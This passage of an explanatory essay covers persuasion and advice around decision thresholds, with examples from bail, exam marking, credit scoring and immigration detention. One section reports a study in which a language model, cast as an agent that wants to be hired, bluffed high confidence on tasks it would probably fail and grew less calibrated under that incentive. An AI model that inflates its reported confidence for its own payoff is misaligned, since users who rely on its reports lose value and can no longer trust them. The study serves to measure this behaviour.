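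In an earlier example, an adviser with a threshold of 0.70 had to mislead a judge with a threshold of 0.75 to free a defendant at 0.72. A recommendation limited to two possible words can free the defendant without deceiving the judge. If "release" openly means 0.70 or more, and true chances are spread evenly, the average in that group is 0.85, which is above the judge's threshold. The judge knows what the word means, and he releases the defendant because he can't distinguish him from the others in the group.

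Smith concludes that, in general, a sender can distort a receiver's actions only when the possible actions are constrained. In the lending example, the lender's average decision is the average chance of repayment plus 0.05, whatever the adviser reports. In the bail example, a fully informed judge with a threshold of 0.5 would release half of all defendants, but the adviser gets him to release only a quarter.

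### What a binding rule adds

Suppose the judge is even more lenient, with a threshold of 0.3, while the adviser's is 0.75. The defendants the adviser wants to detain comply 37.5% of the time on average, so the judge releases them. Recommending detention for fewer defendants would not help. If any message led to detention, the adviser would want to send it for everyone below 0.75, and the judge knows that. He therefore releases everyone, including defendants below 0.3, whom both would like to detain.

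An adviser does better if it can commit in advance to how it will advise. Suppose it publishes a rule that it will say "detain" only for defendants below 0.6, and the court can check that it follows the rule. The average in that group is 0.3, so the judge is only just willing to detain them all, and the adviser could not get him to detain a wider group. The rule requires the adviser to say "release" for a defendant at 0.65, even though it would rather the judge detained that person. Such a commitment may be easier for an algorithm than for a person, if someone fixes the algorithm's rule in code that others can inspect.

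The judge's expected loss under this arrangement is the same as if he released everyone, because the harm of detaining people between 0.3 and 0.6 cancels the benefit of detaining those below 0.3. In the lending example, by contrast, an adviser able to commit would report every value exactly, because the adviser can't change the average decision and any blurring would only add to its own loss.

Bayesian persuasion means choosing a reporting rule in advance to influence someone who reasons correctly. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced it in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its result truthfully. If the investigation always found the truth, the judge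 would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts 60 in 100, though he knows only 30 are guilty.

Talk alone wouldn't persuade the judge, because this prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts are and would call every defendant guilty. Even with a binding rule, he needs to know accurately what share of defendants are guilty. If the share were 25% and he ran the same investigation, only 44% of the people it implicated would be guilty, and the judge would acquit them all. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the share and faces a judge who does. For problems with two possible states, such as guilt and innocence, it identifies the worst-case shares and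 the best investigations against them.

Real commitments may hold only some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank that usually publishes its official report but sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader chooses, and readers can't tell which they have received. In the bail example with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.75, suppose the adviser keeps to its published rule 90% of the time and otherwise says "detain" about everyone below 0.75. The published cut-off then has to fall from 0.60 to about 0.58 to keep the judge willing to detain. If the adviser keeps to the rule less than about 56% of the time, no published cut-off works, and the judge releases everyone. A somewhat unreliable commitment can therefore be nearly as useful to the adviser as a perfect one, but below a certain level of reliability it is no more useful than a recommendation made without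 any commitment.

### Votes as coarsened evidence

So far the judge has had no evidence of his own. If he has some, such as his impression of the defendant in the courtroom, he combines it with the recommendation instead of simply following or ignoring the recommendation. A report of 0.8 instead of 0.9 changes how bad that impression must be before he detains the defendant. This threshold can vary continuously, even though he still either releases or detains.

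Li, Rosen and Suen (2001), in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, use this point to connect yes-or-no decisions with Crawford and Sobel's result. Two members of a hiring committee each have private evidence about a candidate and must accept or reject him. Both want to hire good candidates, but they weigh a wrong hire against a wrong rejection differently. If the committee asked both to report their evidence in full and added up the reports, the keener member would overstate his evidence and the warier one would understate hers.

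Li and colleagues prove that if the members' costs differ at all, any decision rule that responds consistently to stronger evidence must sort each member's evidence into categories. Two categories amount to a vote, and three to a vote with the option of abstaining. Li and colleagues add that if only one member had private evidence, he could never convey more than two categories, because he could not credibly show how strong it was. If their aims are close enough, an adviser can therefore sometimes use a finer scale with a judge who has his own evidence than with one who has none.

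Voting limits exaggeration without eliminating it. A member who wants to hire someone in his own field votes yes on weaker evidence than he would if everyone shared what they knew. His colleague responds by demanding stronger evidence before she votes yes, which pushes his standard lower still. In one of Li and colleagues' numerical examples, both members think a wrong hire is about twice as bad as a wrong rejection, and they prefer a rule that requires two yes votes. If they set their standards cooperatively, they would keep agreeing on that rule until one thought a wrong hire was 0.6 times as bad and the other 3.4 times. When they vote strategically, they start to disagree at 1.6 and 2.4.

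Li and colleagues show that, with the right voting rule, both members of the committee still do better than if either handed the decision to the other. Letting members abstain helps further when their differences are small enough for a third category to work. Celik and Severinov build on this model and find that the worst mistakes happen when the two members see opposite signals, each confirming that member's own bias.

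### Limiting choices or limiting information

An authority that distrusts a judge can limit what he may decide, for example with a guideline that allows only two sentences, or limit what he knows, for example with a tool that reports only "high" or "low". Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, prove that the problems of designing these two limits are equivalent, so solving one also solves the other.

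The two methods affect the same person differently, however. In the paper's example, m is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and someone wants his decision to match it. If he learns only whether m is above 1/3, he chooses the midpoint of that range, which is 1/6 or 2/3. If he knows m exactly but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, he picks the nearer one, so he switches at 5/12. When m is between 1/3 and 5/12, he therefore chooses 2/3 under the first method and 1/6 under the second. The equivalence holds only between one problem and a suitably altered version of the other, in which the payoffs change and the values of m swap roles with the possible decisions.

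The proof uses a yes-or-no decision. An adviser offers a judge a short menu of tests, each of which shows only whether the defendant is above a certain cut-off. The judge picks one test, sees the result, and releases or detains the defendant. The judge's threshold is private, so the adviser doesn't know which test he will want. The cut-offs also divide the scale into bands, and telling the judge which band the defendant is in leads to the same outcome.

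Suppose the menu has cut-offs at 0.6 and 0.8, and defendants' chances are spread evenly. A judge with a threshold of 0.75 picks the test at 0.8, and one with a threshold of 0.65 picks the test at 0.6. If the adviser shows both judges three bands instead, defendants in the middle band have an average chance of 0.7. The first judge detains them and the second releases them, as they would have with their chosen tests. An adviser that faces judges with different thresholds can therefore publish one set of bands instead of a separate yes-or-no label for each judge.

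### When to leave the decision to the judge

In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) considers an agency that runs an algorithm and can either decide a case itself or leave it to someone with private information and different aims. One of Xu's examples is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where maltreatment reports with high enough risk scores go forward automatically and a social worker decides the rest.

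Xu proves that leaving a binary decision to the other person helps if and only if his private information could lead him to either action and the agency would agree with him each time if it knew what he knew. Suppose the agency's threshold for release is 0.75 and the judge's is 0.85. As before, a good sign in the courtroom doubles the odds of compliance and a bad sign halves them, so a defendant scored at 0.8 goes up to 0.89 or down to 0.67. The judge and the agency would both release him in the first case and detain him in the second, so the agency should let the judge decide.

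If a defendant is scored at 0.9, the agency would want to release him after either sign. The judge detains him after a bad sign, because it lowers his score to 0.82. Whether this harms the agency depends on how informative the sign is. In the table, the agency loses 1 from a needless detention and 3 from a harmful release, so its expected loss is 0.30 if it releases the defendant without asking the judge.

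| Effect of a bad sign on the odds | Judge's estimate after it | Judge's decision after it | Agency's expected loss if the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls by a fifth | 0.88 | release | 0.30 |
| halves | 0.82 | detain | 0.40 |
| falls by three quarters | 0.69 | detain | 0.24 |

A moderately informed judge is worse for the agency here than one who knows almost nothing, because he learns just enough to depart from the action the agency prefers. Xu proves that this can happen in general, and that letting the judge decide does harm at some scores whenever the two thresholds differ and his information is imperfect. Rules that always require a human decision therefore do harm at those scores. Xu reads the European Union's requirement that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively as such a rule.

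The same disagreement can make the most accurate algorithm a poor choice for the agency. Suppose 80% of defendants comply, and the best available algorithm sorts them into two equal groups with compliance rates of 0.7 and 0.9. The agency releases the 0.9 group itself. In the 0.7 group, even a good sign raises the judge's estimate of compliance only to 0.82, which is too low for him, so the whole group stays in jail. The agency's average loss is 0.50. With no algorithm, the judge would start from an estimate of 0.8 for every defendant and release those with a good sign, and the agency's average loss would be 0.47.

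A deliberately blurred algorithm does better than either. If it moves a quarter of the 0.9 group at random into the lower group, the compliance rate there rises to 0.74. A good sign now raises the judge's estimate to just over 0.85, so he releases those defendants, and the agency's average loss falls to 0.43. This fits Xu's general finding that when the most accurate algorithm is not the best, the best one keeps as much information as possible on one side and restricts it on the other. To find the right amount of blurring, the agency needs to know the judge's threshold and the quality of his information. If it moved slightly too few people, a good sign would not be enough to change his mind about the lower group.

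### Whether reputation keeps an adviser honest

An adviser and a judge usually meet more than once, so the adviser might tell the truth to protect its reputation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tests this idea in a model of an AI agent and a user. In each round, the agent learns whether it will probably succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays the agent to do the task or does it herself. She doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or merely wants to be paid. She sees how well it does only if she hires it, just as a judge sees how a defendant behaves only by releasing him.

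Arghal and colleagues prove that, in a two-round game, a strategic agent is never fully honest in equilibrium when its report affects what it earns. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute every failure to bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing. How much it bluffs depends on its reputation and on how much it values the current fee. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure claims high confidence every time. An agent that would lose the user's trust after a failure bluffs every time if it values the current fee enough, and some of the time otherwise. Understating its confidence can benefit the agent only if the user thinks it is more likely to be strategic than honest.

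The researchers then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that errors in self-assessment could not explain false reports. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably succeed at. A high report thus multiplies the odds that it will probably succeed by only about 1.8. The model bluffed 72% of the time where the theory predicted it always would. It expected the user to hire it after a high report only 68% of the time, although she always would.

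The incentives also distorted reports on real tasks. When the model estimated its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly, playing the game increased the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Its confidence was 29 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones without the game, but only 14 points higher with it. The experiments used a formula for perfect reasoning in place of a human user, and all the reports came from a single model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other settings.

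Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who believed the model's reports in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she understood exactly how the agent bluffed, and she responded as well as possible, she could recover only about 29% of that loss, because the reports did not contain the information she needed to recover the rest.

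## What happens at cut-offs in exams, credit, bail and immigration detention

Some cut-offs are binding, meaning that a rule turns the score into a yes or a no and nobody may depart from it. Whoever sets the score therefore also settles the decision. With an exam pass mark, for example, the marker is the adviser, and a printed rule replaces a judge who might misread the score or bring a prior opinion to it.

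### Teachers at the pass mark

High school students in New York State take the Regents Examinations, which are scored from 0 to 100. In the 2000s they needed at least 65 in each of five core subjects for a Regents diploma, and students in the older year groups could get a lesser diploma with 55. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. In maths and science, they had to mark any paper that scored between 60 and 64 again, and principals could order the same for papers between 50 and 54.

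*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) analyses the results of 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. If teachers mark without regard to the pass mark, the number of papers should change smoothly from one score to the next. Instead, there were too few papers just below 55 and 65 and too many at or just above them. Students could hardly have produced this pattern, since only the markers had the charts that convert raw points into final scores.

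To estimate how many scores teachers had inflated, the researchers excluded the scores around each pass mark and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many papers would have received each score without inflation. Suppose it predicts 1,000 papers between 60 and 64 and 210 at the pass mark of 65, but the actual counts are 560 and 650. Then 440 papers are missing below the pass mark and there are 440 extra papers at it. In the real data the two counts also matched closely, and the researchers averaged them. They concluded that teachers had inflated 5.7% of all papers, or about 93,000, and 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

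The inflation was obvious near the pass mark but would have been very hard to see in the average score. If each inflated paper gained three points, the average over all papers rose by less than 0.2 points. An adviser who wants only to change decisions can leave most reports unchanged, as in the bail example where someone checks the adviser's accuracy.

Most premises of the threshold argument hold here. The threshold is fixed and public, the score affects the result only by being above or below it, and the teacher knows which scores pass. But the premise that the adviser can report anything holds only near the pass mark. Dee and colleagues assume that teachers didn't try to rescue papers more than about five points below it, and the data fit that assumption. Even within that range, teachers sometimes couldn't hit the pass mark exactly, because one more raw point on an English essay typically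 added four points to the final score, turning a 63 into a 67. This made no difference, since any score at or above the pass mark was enough.

Teachers left more than half of the scores just below a pass mark unchanged, although they could have raised them. The share they inflated varied by school, from 24% at the 10th percentile to almost 60% at the 90th. School ratings, performance pay and graduation rules did not explain these differences or the practice as a whole. Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Teachers inflated the scores of Black and Hispanic students more often than those of other students, almost entirely because Black and Hispanic students were more likely to score close to a pass mark.

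The state ended the practice without changing the pass mark. In 2011 it told schools to stop re-marking papers that had just failed, and score inflation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools do the marking, and the inflation disappeared.

These reforms also made it possible to estimate how inflation affected students, by comparing how outcomes changed for students whose scores it had affected and for other students. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for the most advanced diploma by about 10 points. Students who fail have to learn the material again, so those who pass because of inflation may lack the foundation for harder courses. Teachers controlled who passed, but passing was not always better for the student. Other research is also mixed. Dee and colleagues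 cite a Swedish study in which an inflated score led to an extra half-year to a year of education, and an American one in which students from middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out later.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

A lender does not have to follow a credit score, but may do so almost automatically. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether producing the score is then itself a decision.

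A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, gave it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent. The court ruled that calculating a score counts as such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bureau knows how the score came about but would owe no explanation,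 having decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling fits the idea of control without command. SCHUFA cannot order a bank to refuse a loan, but the court considered what banks do once they have the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was poor. A good score did not guarantee approval, because the bank might still refuse for another reason, such as a lack of collateral. SCHUFA therefore had nearly full control over refusals and much less over approvals. In terms of the threshold argument, a low enough report always leaves the lender's judgement below the threshold, but for some applicants no report is high enough to bring it above.

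Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score depends on how its decisions would change if the score changed, and a list of refusals may not be enough to show this. A lender who reads every application carefully and usually agrees with the score leaves much the same record as one who looks only at the score. To distinguish them, a court would need cases in which the score and the rest of the file support different decisions, or evidence about how the lender works.

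The court went further in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that it lists the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would make it easier to use such decisions for contracts, even where a person could have decided instead. It would still apply to decisions "based solely on automated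 processing", so it would still matter when a score amounts to a decision.

### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

Bail cut-offs are usually advisory. Kentucky's law of June 2011, for example, recommended release without money bail for defendants who scored 13 points or fewer. The law did not change how defendants were scored.

Albright first compared how bail decisions changed over time on the two sides of that cut-off, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges had chosen lenient bail, which requires no money, in 31% of the cases that the recommendation would later cover. Afterwards that share rose by 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The recommendation may not explain the whole increase, because the law also required officers to tell judges each defendant's risk level, which had been optional.

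To deal with this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above a cut-off, who have almost the same score. The table shows how much more often judges gave lenient bail to defendants just below each cut-off than to those just above it.

| Scores compared | What changes at the cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 | "moderate" becomes "high"; after the law, the recommendation also stops | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
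| 5 and 6 | "low" becomes "moderate" | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The recommendation did not exist before the law, so the 6.5-point gap in that period reflects the change of word and the greater likelihood that defendants who scored 14 had a felony conviction. Both differences remained after the law, so the increase from 6.5 to 12.7 leaves about 6.2 points to attribute to the recommendation.

Some of that increase could still come from judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time. The second row of the table helps to estimate how much. Between scores of 5 and 6, only the word for the risk level changes, and its effect before the law was 80% of its effect afterwards. Albright takes this to mean that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. The 6.2 percentage points may therefore include a fifth of the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". That full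 effect was at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 percentage points, so at most 1.6 should be subtracted. The recommendation alone therefore raised lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges gave lenient bail to only 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

That range allows for uncertainty about who had heard the level, but not for chance. The data cover less than three months before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise and the true effect could be outside the range. A second check supports the same conclusion. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge can see without a tool that they are low-risk, so hearing the level should have given him no new information. Lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

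This is the best field evidence against the premise that a recommendation affects the decision only through the judge's assessment of the case. The judges seem to have kept their view of the defendant but changed how much assurance they wanted. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. Some New York judges have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a man freed on low bail killed people, and part of the criticism was that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. But the Kentucky figures would look the same if judges had followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid having to justify departing from it.

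Even with this extra influence, the legislature was far from fully controlling bail decisions. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, so judges still set money bail or refused release in more than half of the cases where the law advised against it. Among defendants who scored 13 points, lenient bail rose from 18% to about 28%. Many judges evidently had thresholds, or views of the defendants, that a recommendation of fixed strength could not overcome.

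### A city where the tool can also recommend detention

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new crime, whereas Kentucky's law never recommended detention. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes.

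Where the recommendation switches from release to detention, the release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points. If no judge reacts against the advice, the switch changes the outcome for about 14 in every 100 defendants at the cut-off and makes no difference to the other 86. The premise that some reports lead to release and others to detention therefore holds for only a minority of these defendants. The recommendation may not account for the whole drop, because the printed score also changes from 5 to 6 at the cut-off. Unlike in Kentucky, there is no earlier period with the score alone to use as a comparison.

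Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. A judge who trusted the score but used a more lenient threshold than the tool's would release some people against its advice but would never detain anyone against it. A mixture of strict and lenient judges could produce overrides in both directions, so the override rates alone don't prove that judges ranked defendants differently from the tool.

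The earlier finding that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at equal release rates does show this. It relies heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without random assignment or any assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The estimate changed little when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, so the judges were probably not just trying to prevent a different kind of misconduct.

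The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating factors that court staff had noted in the report. These judges set money bail more often, were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement, and in a survey put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

Xu and Dean's assumption that the judge has no private information fails for both groups. Nine judges in ten would have done better if the algorithm's advice had overridden their own impressions. The other one in ten had useful knowledge, which an adviser who exaggerated to be safe would have overridden too. An adviser can't easily treat the two groups differently, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which group each belongs to. The study also doesn't show how much the advice helped, because all these judges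 had seen it and were compared with an algorithm that decides alone.

### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

The randomised Utah trial of the Public Safety Assessment, described earlier, measured the effect of advice more directly. Seeing the assessment made judges somewhat less likely to impose cash bail against its advice, but most of the disagreement between judges and the assessment remained.

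Imai and colleagues had earlier analysed a trial of the same tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, and published the first results in 2023. They recorded three grades of decision: a signature bond (which requires no money in advance), a small cash bail and a large cash bail. In the first 1,891 cases, showing the judge the assessment made little overall difference to the decisions or to how defendants behaved afterwards. Weak evidence suggested that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated as risky, effects that would partly cancel out in the total.

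A response this small weakens the premise that the adviser can move the judge's assessment to either side of the threshold. If the assessment hardly changes with the recommendation, it doesn't matter how precisely the adviser knows the judge's cut point. But the trials can't rule out that a stronger message would have worked, because a fixed formula set the tool's scores and nobody was choosing reports to steer the judge.

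Whether advice appears to change a bail decision also depends on how a researcher groups the three grades. Suppose a judge who would have set bail at 5,000 dollars sets it at 500 after seeing a favourable assessment. If the researcher records only "cash bail" or "no cash bail", the data show no change, although the defendant may now be able to pay and go home. If the researcher divides small from large bail instead, the data show a change. A judge choosing among three grades has at least two thresholds, and a tool can move the decision across one without moving it across the other.

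A later analysis of the Dane County trial, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, compared the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail with what defendants would have done if released. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's choices more accurate, and following the tool's recommendations automatically would have made them less accurate. This is compatible with the finding by Angelova and colleagues that an algorithm outperforms 90% of judges, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm the same release rate as each judge, which tests only how well it ranks people. The Dane County analysis tested the recommendations as printed, including their threshold, and a tool that ranks people well can still recommend cash bail too often. The earlier report on the trial had already suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless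 one puts a very high weight on preventing new crimes.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decide whether to detain people during their deportation cases. Like bail judges, they consider the risk of flight and danger to the public, and they get a recommendation from a risk-assessment tool. The tool could originally recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE revised it several times to recommend release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people, and on 5 June 2017 it removed the release recommendation altogether. It also cut referrals by two-thirds, and after that the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

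*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions shortly before and after that date. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers rejected detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and when they did, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

An officer who treated the recommendation as evidence should have changed how he read it. Suppose the old tool recommended detention for 60 people, whose average chance of complying was 0.5, and the new one adds 30 people with an average of 0.8. The average among everyone recommended for detention rises to 0.6. A detention recommendation now implies less risk than it did, so officers should depart from it more readily. In fact, they responded to recommendations in almost the same way after the agency changed how the tool produced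 them. The threshold argument depends on this stability because it assumes that the adviser knows how the decision-maker will react. The loan officer in the previous section, by contrast, worked out what the adviser was doing and corrected for it.

ICE officers may have had little freedom to make corrections because, unlike independent bail judges, they answer to supervisors who can reverse their decisions. Hausman calls the result a policy change carried out through software and suggests that agencies should make such changes openly. For these officers, a recommendation can be closer to an order than to advice, so the case may be better evidence of how an agency controls its staff than of how an adviser persuades a judge. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman cannot tell how much of the fall came from the new scores and how much from the missing recommendation,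 a distinction that Kentucky's law made visible.

Even before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. The table compares this pattern with bail judges' decisions and with a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which Hausman cites. The judges in that study received a tool's recommendations on diverting offenders to a lighter sentence.

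| Who decides | Lenient advice overridden | Harsh advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail judges after June 2011 | about 54% | none given |
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Judges advised on diversion | 57% | 27% |
| ICE officers before June 2017 | well over half | almost none |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because the tools recommend leniency for very different shares of people. The mid-Atlantic city is the only place in the table where decision-makers rejected harsh advice more often than lenient advice, and the law there directs judges to release most defendants. Elsewhere, they were more likely to follow advice to detain people or sentence them more heavily than advice to be lenient. An adviser has this one-sided control over a decision-maker with a high threshold for saying yes.

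Since July 2025, a broader policy has reduced the tool's influence on detention decisions. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* reports the government's position that people it classes as applicants for admission must stay in detention. ICE may release them only on parole, a special permission under immigration law, and they cannot ask an immigration judge for bond. For anyone the policy covers, an ordinary recommendation to release would have no effect, however low the risk, so there is no longer a cut point between detention and release.

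Risk-assessment algorithms are still debated, and Khanal (2026), in *Detained by Design*, argues that they undermine justice in humanitarian immigration cases. A February letter from the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026) said that federal courts were clogged with challenges to the detention policy and that judges had rejected it. ICE was holding 66,978 people on 9 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Non-Detained Docket (NDD)*.
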